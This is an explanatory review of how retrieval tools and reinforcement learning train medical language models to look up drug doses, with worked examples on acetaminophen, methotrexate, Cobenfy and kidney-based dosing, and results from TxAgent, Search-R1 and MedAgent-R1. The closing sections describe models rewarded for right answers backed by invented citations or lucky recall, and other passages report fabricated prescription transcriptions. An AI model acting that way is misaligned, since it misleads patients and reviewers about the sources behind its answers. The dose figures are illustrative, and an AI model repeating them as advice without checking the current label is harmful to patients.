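# Reinforcement learning that teaches medical language models to look up drug doses and other critical facts

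## Why language models get doses wrong, and what this training tries to change

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. People increasingly ask chatbots built on these models everyday health questions, often about how much of a medicine to take, how soon to take more, or what not to combine it with. The answers read equally smoothly whether the figures in them are right or wrong. Researchers call a statement a *hallucination* if the model presents it as fact but it is false or no reliable source supports it. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) lists incorrect drug dosages among the forms of hallucination in medicine.

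One remedy is to give the model a search tool and train it to look up doses and other *critical facts*, then answer from what it finds. Critical facts are details that can harm a patient if wrong, even when the rest of the answer is right, such as a dose, a unit, a route, an interval, a maximum dose or a contraindication (a condition that rules the drug out). The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and the training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

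### The parts of a dose

How much Extra Strength Tylenol can an adult take for a headache? Tylenol is an American brand of acetaminophen, which most of the world calls paracetamol. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the relevant figures from the product labels. Even for this easy question, the answer has seven parts, each of which can be wrong separately.

| Part | Right answer for this product | A nearby wrong answer |
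|---|---|---|
| Drug | acetaminophen | ibuprofen, which has its own limits |
| Amount | 1,000 mg (two 500 mg caplets) | 2,000 mg |
| Unit | milligrams | caplets, with the strength left out |
| Route | by mouth | a dose meant for a drip |
| Interval | 6 hours | 4 hours, which belongs to Regular Strength |
| Maximum in 24 hours | 3,000 mg | 4,000 mg, the general ceiling for the drug |
| Patient | an adult | a child, whose dose goes by weight |

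The parts also constrain one another. The amount and interval rows allow an adult to take 1,000 mg every six hours, which adds up to 4,000 mg a day, a third more than the product's maximum. So an answer that gets the other six rows right but omits the daily maximum can lead someone to exceed it.

Kousar and colleagues found a real case of this kind, in which a Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, approved it because the daily total came to 4,000 mg. It never compared the single dose with the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. Methotrexate leaves less room for error. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take it once a week, so a fluent answer that names the right drug and tablet but says "daily" instead of "weekly" describes a sevenfold overdose, which can kill. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests whether automated graders detect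 such errors, using a prompt that changes exactly one dose or schedule in a medical answer.

For many prescription drugs, the right dose depends most on the patient. The kidneys clear many medicines from the body, and clinicians lower the dose when clearance falls. They commonly estimate clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is (140 − age) × weight in kilograms, divided by 72 × the creatinine level in his blood in mg/dL. With a creatinine of 1.2, a 40-year-old man who weighs 80 kg has an estimated clearance of about 93 mL per minute, while an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg has about 42. A dose that is right for the first man could be too high for the second. Contraindications also depend on the patient. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested models in simulated consultations and found that they struggled to take contraindications and drug interactions into account, especially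 when the dialogue implied the risk without stating it.

### Why memory is a bad place to keep a dose

A model that answers without looking anything up relies on its *parametric memory*, the numerical weights fixed during training. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. It therefore stores a dose only as a tendency for certain digits to follow certain words, not as an entry in a table of drugs.

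Next-fragment prediction is a poor fit for dosing figures, partly because they are rare. The 3,000 mg daily limit for one acetaminophen product appears only on its label and on pages that copy it, while the drug's general 4,000 mg limit appears much more widely, so a model is more likely to produce the general figure. Wrong figures also look almost exactly like right ones. Regular Strength Tylenol has a daily limit of 3,250 mg, which makes three different maxima for the same painkiller, each correct in some context. Next-fragment prediction gives no special weight to the digit that matters, so a model can score well on a sentence even when it gets that digit wrong.

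Doses are even harder to memorise when they depend on the patient's weight or kidney function, because there is no single number to learn. When a manufacturer revises a drug's label, a database can carry the new figure the same day, but a model's weights keep the old one until someone retrains it.

Asking the same model again is a weak check on any of this. Kousar and colleagues put each of their questions to each model five times. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest OpenAI model in their test, gave its own most common verdict in 93.6% of runs, and that verdict was right for 54.8% of the questions. (How far a model's confidence tracks its accuracy is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

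### How much of the problem is missing knowledge?

If models get doses wrong because they lack the figure, then supplying the figure should fix it. The evidence is less encouraging than that.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven tasks. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model, even though the medical models had been trained on more medical text. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

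Kim and colleagues reprint an example from earlier work that illustrates the difference. Asked about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has suspected Lyme disease, the model recommends tetracycline, although amoxicillin is the safe and effective treatment in pregnancy. The model may well have had every fact it needed, but it failed to connect the drug to the pregnancy. A search for "Lyme disease treatment" would not necessarily have fixed that.

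If the physicians' 64% figure is right, look-up could fix about a third of the remaining errors. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* advises treating that figure cautiously because it comes from one study and one dataset. The physicians' annotation tasks also concerned case histories (putting events in order, interpreting laboratory results, proposing diagnoses), which require more inference than stating a maximum daily dose. For plain dosing questions, missing or garbled knowledge could easily account for a larger share of errors.

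The gap between general and medical models is also uncertain. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with hallucination in 64% of responses from medically tuned models and 67% from general ones. Both rates are high partly because the researchers kept prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated every time, according to the study's journal version. Neither study suggests that extra medical training alone solves the problem.

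Newer models have replaced the ones that Kim and colleagues tested, so the percentages from that study are a poor guide to current systems. Kousar and colleagues have since tested the question about knowledge and reasoning more directly with DoseBench, which contains 230 consumer questions about adult doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen. Two annotators marked each proposed dose as permitted (74 questions), prohibited (114) or impossible to judge because information was missing or the case called for clinical judgement (42). Eight models answered the questions first unaided and then with a sheet of the relevant label facts, which is roughly what a flawless search would return.

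Unaided, the models scored between 44.8% and 62.2%, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6%. All eight improved with the sheet, but the median gain was only 3.7 percentage points, and the median change in wrongly approved doses was zero. GPT-5.6-terra did better than most, rising from 54.8% to 67.0%, but it approved 17 of the 114 prohibited doses both with and without the sheet. It also got worse at recognising questions that nobody could answer from the information given, falling from 78.6% to 66.7%. Apparently, a page of figures makes a model more willing to give a verdict when it should decline to. DoseBench covers only two over-the-counter drugs and no doses that depend on weight or kidney function, so its results should not be generalised far. Within that narrow field, they support the physicians' conclusion that having a rule and applying it are different abilities,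 and that many errors come from failing to apply it.

The strongest recent models show the same split in clinical work more broadly. On the 333 tasks of *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis 90.7% of the time but met all the criteria for a task in only 29.4% of cases, the best result of any model. One criterion was using all the tools a task required, and no model scored above 53.8% on it. These models know a great deal of medicine but often skip steps a careful clinician would take. They are unreliable even at copying. When GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 transcribed Indian outpatient prescriptions for *RxScribe Bench* (2026), each produced between 530 and 600 fabrications in the medication category, close to one per run.

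### Looking it up

*Retrieval* means fetching text from outside the model and adding it to the model's input before the model answers. In the basic form, often called retrieval-augmented generation, a fixed program uses the user's question to search a collection of documents, then pastes the best-matching passages above the question. This process doesn't change the model's weights.

Giving a model drug knowledge can help a lot. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports a paired comparison on 213 prescriptions. Without added drug knowledge, the model hallucinated in its reviews of 42 prescriptions (19.7%), and 19 of those 42 cases were wrong dosing advice. With the added knowledge, it hallucinated on 10 (4.7%). Eight of those 10 cases involved drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs.

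That is a far bigger improvement than the fact sheet produced in DoseBench, probably because the tasks differ. A prescription already states the drug, the amount and the schedule, so the reviewer mostly has to compare them with a package insert. The DoseBench questions come from people who have already taken some tablets and are asking about the next one. The model has to work out what they took and when, add up a rolling total, and notice what they forgot to mention.

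Kousar and colleagues tried a rule-based checker that extracted the drug, dose and time from each question and applied the label limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. Fixed rules handle everyday language poorly, which is why people want to use a language model. Using a calculator for the arithmetic helps only if the inputs are right. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a Cockcroft–Gault calculation that succeeds because the notes state every variable. The remaining errors across its calculators come either from misread patient details or, when the details are read correctly, from problems such as unit conventions and rounding. When conversions between steroid doses fail, the patient details have mostly been read correctly.

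Fixed retrieval also searches only once, using the user's own words. If the passage it returns describes the wrong product, nothing triggers a second search. And nobody has trained the model to prefer the passage to its own memory. Kim and colleagues observe that retrieval can be less effective when a model has trouble reconciling the retrieved text with its existing knowledge. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* concludes that retrieval, grounding, constrained outputs and verification can each reduce errors, but that none is sufficient alone.

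### Training by trial and score

The following sections describe an approach that lets the model control its own searches and trains it to do so well. The *policy* is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next step, which may be a line of reasoning, a search query or the final answer. An *observation* is the text that a search returns. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the question through any searches to the answer, and its *reward* is the score it receives.

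Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, formalise such systems as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The model can't see the true state of the world, only the observations its actions return. They also note that an error in an early step can spread and accumulate through later ones. In a dosing question, if the model opens the wrong label at step two, every later step relies on the wrong information, even if the model reads that label carefully.

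Medical models in this line of work often use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question it samples a group of trajectories from the current policy and compares them with each other. If trajectory *i* earns reward r_i, its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then adjusts the weights in proportion to the size of each trajectory's advantage, making the model's own steps more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Practical implementations also limit how much one update can change the policy.

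Suppose the question is "What is the maximum daily dose of Extra Strength Tylenol?" and the reward is 1 for 3,000 mg and 0 for anything else. The table below shows the results for four trajectories. The last column shows the results if the model happens to recall the right figure in B.

| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if B recalls 3,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds the right label, answers 3,000 mg | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
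| B: does not search, answers 4,000 mg | 0 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| C: opens the Regular Strength label, answers 3,250 mg | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| D: finds the right label, copies the single dose, answers 1,000 mg | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

In the original group, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and the other three have advantages of −0.58 each. Training therefore makes the steps in A, including its search, more likely. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

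In the last column, the mean is 0.5, and B's lucky recall earns exactly as much reinforcement as A's look-up. The update makes two of the three trajectories that searched less likely, so averaged over this group it favours not searching. The training worked correctly, but the reward depended only on the final figure. The design of the reward therefore decides most of what the model learns.

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by experts or a stronger model. Imitation is good at teaching form, such as how to phrase a query or where to put a citation. But a worked example that ends in "3,000 mg" also trains the model to produce that figure after that question, which encourages it to store the number in its parameters, where it is least reliable. The model also practises only on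 its teacher's trajectories, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, such as opening the wrong drug label.

Developers tend to combine imitation and reinforcement learning. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common sequence in which a model gains basic competence through imitation, then refines it through reinforcement learning. The imitation stage may be unnecessary in some settings. The paper cites AlphaMed, a model that developed useful medical reasoning from rule-based rewards on multiple-choice questions, without worked reasoning to copy. Combining reinforcement learning with retrieval is less common. Of the twenty medical systems the paper lists under reinforcement learning, three (MedResearcher-R1, Deep-DxSearch and QuarkMed) also appear under retrieval.

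The physicians' finding explains the appeal of combining retrieval with reinforcement learning. Retrieval alone supplies missing facts but does not change the model's habits. Reinforcement learning acts on the whole trajectory, so it could in principle also improve how the model chooses a drug label, reads it and applies it to the patient, where many of the errors seem to occur. Whether it does so for doses has to be tested by experiment.

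### True, supported, and actually used

Judging the results of such training requires keeping apart three properties that a good answer has all at once.

The answer "3,000 mg" is *true* if that is the maximum for this product, *grounded* if the text it cites supports it, and *determined* by that text if the model gave the figure because of what it read.

Whether an answer is true is separate from whether it is grounded, meaning that the cited source supports it. Suppose someone with a box of Extra Strength acetaminophen caplets asks for the maximum daily dose. If the model answers 3,000 mg and cites a page about the causes of headaches that contains no dose, the answer is true but not grounded. If it answers 4,000 mg and cites a page that gives the general ceiling for acetaminophen, the citation supports the answer, but the answer is wrong for those caplets. Grounding protects a patient only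 if the source is correct and applies to the case.

The remaining combination is the hardest to detect. The model recalls 3,000 mg, runs a search because training has rewarded searching, and cites the drug label for an answer it would have given anyway. The figure is correct and the label supports it, so a reader cannot tell this answer from one the model took from the label.

An experiment can show whether a model takes a dose from the retrieved text or from memory. The experimenter changes the figure in the text, say from 3,000 to 2,500 mg, and asks the question again several times. If the answers change to 2,500 mg, the model is using the text; if they stay at 3,000 mg, it is relying on memory. The altered figure has to be plausible, because a model should reject an absurd one. The difference matters when a manufacturer lowers a limit, because a model that relies on memory will give the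 old figure even while citing the updated label.

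## How the model looks up a dose, step by step

Suppose a 70-year-old with schizophrenia wants to know the highest recommended dose of Cobenfy, a recently approved drug that combines xanomeline and trospium chloride. The maximum on the American label is 125 mg of xanomeline with 30 mg of trospium twice a day for younger adults, but only 100 mg with 20 mg twice a day for older patients. A model that opened the right label but used the dose for younger adults would recommend 25% too much xanomeline and 50% too much trospium.

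Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, use this question to demonstrate the system their paper is named after. TxAgent is a small language model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained to answer drug questions by querying outside databases. It works with ToolUniverse, a collection of 211 tools. Each tool has a name, a short description and a list of the arguments it accepts, such as the name of a drug. The Cobenfy trajectory goes like this:

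1. The model writes a short thought about what it needs, which is dosing information and anything specific to older patients.
2. Its prompt has no room for 211 tool descriptions, so it calls ToolRAG, a search engine for tools, and describes the kind of tool it wants.
3. It picks two of the tools that come back, one for dosage and one for geriatric use, and calls both with the drug's name.
4. ToolUniverse sends the requests to the label database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and returns the text. One passage contains the maximum doses. The other explains that older patients have a higher risk of urinary retention.
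5. The model writes a marker for the final answer, gives 100 mg/20 mg twice daily with the reason, and calls a tool that ends the loop.

Gao and colleagues write step *i* of a trajectory as R_i = {T_i, C_i, E_i}, where T_i is the thought, C_i is the set of retrieval calls and E_i is what those calls return. Before each step, the model receives the question, all the earlier steps and the descriptions of the tools found so far. It can therefore change its approach after an unhelpful result, which the fixed retrieval described earlier can't do.

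The Cobenfy label groups patients by age, so the question needs no arithmetic. A drug whose dose depends on kidney function needs more steps. For example, the 80-year-old man from the previous section weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. If a drug's label halved the dose when clearance fell below 50 mL per minute, the model would have to determine that the dose depends on clearance, get his age, weight and creatinine, calculate a clearance of about 42 mL per minute, and choose the reduced dose. It would then have to cite the passage containing the rule so that a reader could check both the rule and the calculation.

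### The tools

Different tools answer different parts of a dosing question, and only some of them contain doses at all.

| Kind of tool | Example | What it offers | Main weakness for doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label interface | openFDA, DailyMed | The approved text on doses, patient groups and contraindications | One drug can have many labels |
| Drug-name database | RxNorm | Links between brands, ingredients and strengths | Gives no dosing advice |
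| Structured biomedical database | Open Targets, PubChem | Drug targets, disease links, chemical data | Says little about how much to take |
| Guideline or drug-monograph search | A hospital formulary | Recommended regimens, sometimes for uses outside the label | Can disagree with the label |
| Literature search | PubMed | Abstracts of published studies | A dose tested in a trial may not be a recommended dose |
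| Calculator | Cockcroft–Gault | A number computed from patient details | Accepts whatever details it receives |

ToolUniverse draws mainly on openFDA, Open Targets and the Human Phenotype Ontology, a database of disease symptoms. Developers can also keep the list much shorter. The system in *Plan–Act–Verify* (2025) first lists the facts it needs, then queries a fixed set of sources that includes FDA labels, DailyMed, RxNorm and MedlinePlus, a site written for patients.

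Even tools that draw on the same kind of drug label can return different amounts of it. Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*, found that TxAgent's openFDA tools return narrow pieces of a label, so the text is short, but a broad question takes several calls. They added a DailyMed tool that returns more of the label in one call, and this setup had the best accuracy in their comparison. However, the longer text has more rows for the model to confuse.

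The model also uses search to choose a tool. ToolRAG converts the model's request and every tool description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the ten tools whose descriptions match most closely. Accuracy fell when Cofala and colleagues replaced ToolRAG with an older method that matches exact words, because each description is only a sentence or two long and may not contain the word the model used.

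### What can go wrong, and what another search can fix

The loop can fail before it starts. If the model already has a figure in memory, it may answer without searching, and then no tool can correct the figure if it is wrong. (Training can penalize or reward each call, which a later section covers.) The model may also lack a fact about the patient. No drug database contains the 80-year-old's creatinine, so a model without access to his records has to ask for it or decline to give a dose.

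The next step is to search for the drug by name. Gao and colleagues publish the rule that turns one kind of tool call into an openFDA request. The rule searches both brand and generic names, so a search for "acetaminophen" could match the label of either Tylenol product from the previous section. A second search using the brand name would fix this if the user mentioned the brand.

TxAgent handles both brand and generic drug names well. It scored 93.6% with brand names and 93.7% with generic names on the same 3,168 questions. Salt forms can cause less obvious errors. Manufacturers often make a drug as a salt, and a label may give its strength as the weight of the whole salt or of the active part alone. Different salts of a drug can also have different dosing schedules. A search on the plain drug name might return a passage about the wrong salt with no sign of the error, so the model would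 have to check the salt form without being prompted.

Another test by Gao and colleagues shows how easily a drug mix-up can go unnoticed. They replaced the drug names in 626 questions with descriptions of what the drugs do. TxAgent chose the right answer 90.4% of the time but got both the drug and the answer right only 56.5% of the time, so on about a third of the questions it chose the right answer despite misidentifying the drug. This kind of luck is fairly common because the questions were multiple-choice and related drugs share many warnings and side effects, though they are much less likely to share a dose.

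Search is best at correcting outdated memory. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the FDA approved the drug Kisunla in 2024. TxAgent could still give Kisunla's dosage because it fetched the figure from the FDA's records. If the database holds an old label, though, searching it again returns the same label, so the model would need to check the version date or compare a second source.

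Some failures are easy to detect. In one of the paper's examples, TxAgent was checking whether a boy with muscular dystrophy could take a drug called Duvyzat. Its first tool for paediatric use returned nothing relevant, so it searched for another and found that the label supports use in children over six. But TxAgent doesn't always recover, even when a failure is obvious. Cofala and colleagues found that it sometimes repeated a call with the same badly formatted argument name, or picked the wrong tool when a better one was on the list.

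Empty results are more dangerous when the model takes them as evidence that a drug is safe. When asked for a blood pressure drug for a patient with AV block, a heart-conduction disorder, TxAgent retrieved ten candidates. It then searched for labels that list "AV block" as a contraindication, ruled out two of the drugs, and offered the others as suitable. The search might have missed a label that described the condition in different words, which would have left that drug on the list.

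A model can have the right, current label and still take a child's dose from the adult row. Searching again won't help, because it will return the same table. TxAgent adds another risk because it shortens long tool outputs by summarising them itself. If the summary drops the row for children, the later steps won't have it.

Unit errors can be just as hard to notice. If someone enters the 80-year-old's weight as 132, in pounds, the Cockcroft–Gault formula gives a clearance of about 92 mL per minute instead of 42. That is almost the same as the clearance of the healthy 40-year-old in the previous section, and it would lead to the full dose. Entering creatinine in the wrong unit is easier to catch, though a calculator would not prevent either error. His 1.2 mg/dL is about 106 micromoles per litre, and entering 106 gives a clearance below 0.5, which anyone should notice is wrong.

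### Training the arithmetic

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to do the calculation itself. Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, built a training environment that generates unlimited practice problems. It picks a medical formula or scoring scale, draws random patient values from a permitted range, and computes the right answer with ordinary code. The model then works through the problem in writing, without a calculator. Some prompts include the formula, while others require the model to recall it.

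The reward is 1 if the final number is right (within 1% for formulas) and 0 otherwise. The researchers generated 10,000 problems and trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sampling eight attempts per problem. Their test, MedCalc-Eval, covers 629 formulas (including Cockcroft–Gault) and 80 scoring scales.

| Model | MedCalc-Eval, before → after | MedCalc-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 13.1% → 15.6% | 9.7% → 11.5% |
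| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 25.4% → 40.8% | 21.5% → 20.0% |

Training raised the larger model's MedCalc-Eval score by 15 points, putting it well ahead of an untrained model seven times its size, which scored 31.1%. But MedCalc-Eval's problems come from the same generator as the training problems. On MedCalc-Bench, an older test from a different group, the trained model scored slightly lower than it had before training, and lower than that bigger untrained model. The paper's text claims the best results on both tests, but the claim doesn't match its figures for MedCalc-Bench.

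The gap has a few plausible explanations. The training problems are in Chinese and MedCalc-Bench is in English, although the 7-billion-parameter model improved on both. The training problems also list each value with its unit, so the model gets little practice at finding the right values in a messy patient note. Mao and colleagues name realistic free-text notes as a next step and report that unit conversion remains difficult.

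One of their worked examples shows a different problem. The model receives a blood sodium of 1,793.74 mEq/L, which is more than ten times the normal level and impossible in a living patient. It applies the formula for the concentration of the blood and reports the result, 3,607.4, without comment. The generator had produced the impossible value, and the reward checks only whether the model's number matches the formula. This training doesn't reward the model for checking its inputs, which is how it would catch a creatinine value entered in the wrong unit.

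In another example, the model scores the severity of a patient's pneumonia. It writes that the blood pressure criterion has not been met but awards the point for it anyway, and reaches the correct total of 3. A reward based only on the final number would give this muddled reasoning full marks.

For a dosing system, handing the arithmetic to a calculator still seems better, since code doesn't make multiplication errors. The model needs to learn to choose the right formula, enter the right values and judge whether the result makes sense. MedCalc-Env gives it some practice at choosing formulas. But the inputs are tidy, so the model gets little practice at selecting values, and some of the values are impossible, which may discourage it from checking whether results make sense.

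### Learning to search by imitation

Training starts with imitation so that the model can at least complete the lookup loop. A model with no experience of tools may produce mostly malformed calls, and GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. TxAgent is trained only by imitation.

Gao and colleagues needed tens of thousands of worked trajectories, far more than clinicians could reasonably write, so they generated them with GPT-4o. One copy of the model wrote questions from FDA labels and other databases. A second copy, the solver, used real tools to work through each question. A third, the helper, could see the correct answer and gave the solver hints. If the solver reached a wrong answer, the system deleted that step and the solver tried again.

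The researchers then discarded trajectories that had wrong answers or incorrectly formed calls, or that repeated the same thought or call. They also removed any in which the solver used a database identifier that hadn't appeared earlier, since the solver must have made it up. Most relevant for doses, they removed trajectories that relied on general knowledge when they should have used the tool results. This left 85,340 trajectories, with an average of about two steps and three calls each.

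The filter teaches a good habit, but the finished trajectories look more reliable than the process that produced them, because the solver had help from someone who knew the answer and its wrong conclusions were deleted. A student model may learn from them how to respond when a tool returns nothing, but they contain very little about how to notice a wrong conclusion drawn from a good passage.

To turn a trajectory into training examples, the researchers cut it into steps. For each step, the model sees everything that came before and learns to produce the next thought and call, or the final answer. The quantity that training minimises is

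L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed only over the fragments *t* that the model itself should write.

The restriction on the sum is called *masking*. In the Cobenfy trajectory, the label passage that contains "100 mg/20 mg" is part of the input, so the model can condition on it. But only the thoughts, the calls and the final answer contribute to the loss, so training doesn't push the model to predict the passage.

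Without the mask, much of the training would go into predicting the text of drug labels, and the model would memorize fragments of them. It might also learn to write an imitation label passage when it should wait for a real one.

Masking still leaves some incentive to memorise, because the model is trained to produce the final answer, which contains "100 mg/20 mg". However, the passage is in the input, so the model can reduce the loss more easily by copying the figure than by remembering it. In the previous section's imitation example, the model saw a question and an answer with no source to copy from.

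The same reasoning carries over to reinforcement learning, where the model should get neither credit nor blame for observations that came from a database. (A later section describes what happened when the developers of a system called MedAgent-R1 removed the mask.)

Gao and colleagues also tried to keep the model from memorising the tools. They wrote 20 versions of each tool's name and description, swapped them at random during training, shuffled the list of tools and added irrelevant ones. The model therefore had to read the descriptions to choose the right tool.

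### How well TxAgent does

Gao and colleagues built DrugPC, a test of 3,168 questions, from the labels of drugs approved in 2024. TxAgent answered 92.1% of the questions correctly when it had to write an answer before seeing the options, while GPT-4o without tools scored 66.3%. TxAgent led in all eleven categories, including dosage and administration, which has 507 questions.

The comparison somewhat favors TxAgent, because the questions come from the same FDA documents that its tools retrieve, while GPT-4o had to answer without any documents. Two other models had the same tools as TxAgent but failed to produce a valid answer to more than half of the questions.

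In a more informative experiment, GPT-4o replaced the real tools and made up responses to TxAgent's calls from memory. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of DrugPC fell from 93.8% to 72.7%. Like the altered-label test at the end of the previous section, this suggests that many of TxAgent's answers depend on the text it retrieves. The thoughts between calls matter about as much, since a version trained to make calls without writing any thoughts scored 71.5%.

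CURE-Bench offers a harder test with more outside scrutiny. It is a competition in treatment reasoning run by the Harvard laboratory that developed TxAgent, and according to Zitnik Lab's *CUREBench* (2025), 398 teams took part. The organisers kept the answers to its two test sets, of roughly 2,100 and 2,500 questions, hidden from participants. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *CureAgent*, a prize-winning entry, report these scores on the second set:

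| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without TxAgent's training | 29.7% |
| TxAgent | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview, without search | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview, with web search | 81.3% |
| Several TxAgents retrieve, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads and searches | 83.8% |

TxAgent's training made a small model competitive with a much larger one. But a strong general model, a Gemini model from 2025, did better still with an ordinary web search. TxAgent's score here is also far below its 92.1% on DrugPC, which suggests that answering questions from a known label is easier than deciding on a treatment.

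The paper analyzes 73 questions that TxAgent got wrong on a separate validation set. Of these errors, 65.8% involved reasoning or retrieval. In the vast majority of that group, TxAgent had already found enough evidence to answer correctly but failed to use it. Most of the remaining errors were formatting problems, such as an answer the grading program couldn't read.

Two other results support this diagnosis. Xie and Zhang had a single TxAgent retrieve information and Gemini 2.5 Flash interpret it. The pair scored 74.7%, compared with 69.3% for TxAgent alone and 63.1% for Flash alone. Cofala and colleagues gave various models the text that TxAgent had retrieved, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models answered more accurately than TxAgent did. TxAgent's training did help it read, since it outperformed the original Llama model given identical text, but not enough to make up for its small size.

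Xie and Zhang's validation figures are inconsistent, so they need some caution. If TxAgent got 73 of 413 questions wrong, its accuracy was 82.3%, but elsewhere they report 92.0% on the validation set. The 92.0% figure comes from a test of a larger toolbox, in which accuracy fell to 87.5% when ToolUniverse grew from about 200 tools to more than 600. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite at a smaller scale, where accuracy on DrugPC rose from 78.4% with a tenth of the original tools to 93.8% with all of them. More tools probably help until the model starts having trouble choosing among them.

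TxAgent's answers are also unstable. Changing only the setting that controls randomness in its output moved its score on the first test set between 56.7% and 65.2%. Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, found that the answer letter differed in 154 of 155 cases in which a question appeared more than once. A patient who asks about a dose twice should get the same dose, although some of these letter changes would be harmless if the options appeared in a different order each time.

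None of this tests the system on patients. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical systems that plan or use tools and found that most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert reviews.

Reinforcement learning is a natural way to address TxAgent's main weakness, which is failing to use what it has found. ATHENA-R1, described in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (2026), adds reinforcement learning as a second stage and uses a similar set of 212 tools. A later section reports its results.

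## What happens when only the final answer is rewarded

The simplest way to train a model to search is to let it search freely and score only its final answer. Researchers call this score an *outcome reward*. It works well on general-knowledge questions and also raises accuracy on medical ones. In medicine, though, much of the gain can come from better recall of facts, while the evidence the model cites gets worse.

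### One score at the end

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a short prompt telling it to reason each time it receives new information, search whenever it lacks knowledge, and answer once it needs no more information. The model may search any number of times within a fixed limit on steps. When it writes a query between two markers, the surrounding program runs it and adds the top three Wikipedia passages to the trajectory. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink.

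The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly, and 0 otherwise. The model gets no extra reward for searching, writing a good query or reasoning soundly.

The model learned to search even though only its final answer was rewarded. Jin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on two sets of questions and tested them on seven. The trained version with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% across the seven sets. An untrained version scored 30.4% when a fixed program retrieved passages for it, and a version trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine scored 27.6%. For about the first 100 training steps, the model's responses got shorter as it dropped filler. They then grew longer because it searched more often. Without the masking of retrieved passages described in the previous section, the average fell to 34.3%.

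Outcome rewards are appealing because they need only questions and their answers, not the tens of thousands of worked trajectories used to train TxAgent. *ReSearch* (2025) describes another system that learned to search through GRPO without worked reasoning to copy. Comparing two strings also takes almost no computation and gives an unambiguous result. Jin and colleagues chose a fixed rule over a learned grader partly to save computing power and partly because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training.

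Medicine has plenty of suitable questions, since every licensing exam comes with an answer key. Answers about doses are a little harder to grade. Exact matching would reject "3 g" when the key has "3,000 mg", and a rule that checked only the amount would accept an answer with the wrong dosing interval.

The bigger problem is the one in the first section's Tylenol example, where a lucky recall earned as much as a look-up. Training therefore favours looking things up only to the extent that this produces more right answers:

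advantage of searching = P(right answer after searching) − P(right answer from memory).

The difference was large for the questions in Search-R1, judging by the model's scores of 43.1% after training with search and 27.6% after training without it. Search has less room to help on medical exam questions, because models already know so much of the material. The difference is also an average over the training questions. Suppose a model remembers the doses of common drugs but not of rare ones. If most of its training questions are about common drugs, it can earn most of its reward from memory, and it may then answer from memory for rare drugs too, where it most needs to look up the label.

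The outcome reward also leaves the model's explanation unscored, so when the answer is right, training reinforces any invented citation along with it.

### Right answers with invented support

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured how much this matters. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and gave it three search tools: one for clinical guidelines and drug labels, one for a database of drugs and diseases, and one for PubMed abstracts. The model had to end each trajectory with a short evidence summary that cited a numbered observation for every claim, followed by an answer.

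They first trained the model by imitation on 38,000 trajectories from stronger models, keeping a trajectory only if its answer was right and an automatic checker found its evidence summary well supported on average. They then used GRPO to train two versions of this model, one with an outcome reward and the other with a reward that also depends on whether the cited text supports the claims (described in a later section). Both versions use the same starting model, tools and training questions, so differences between them should come from the reward.

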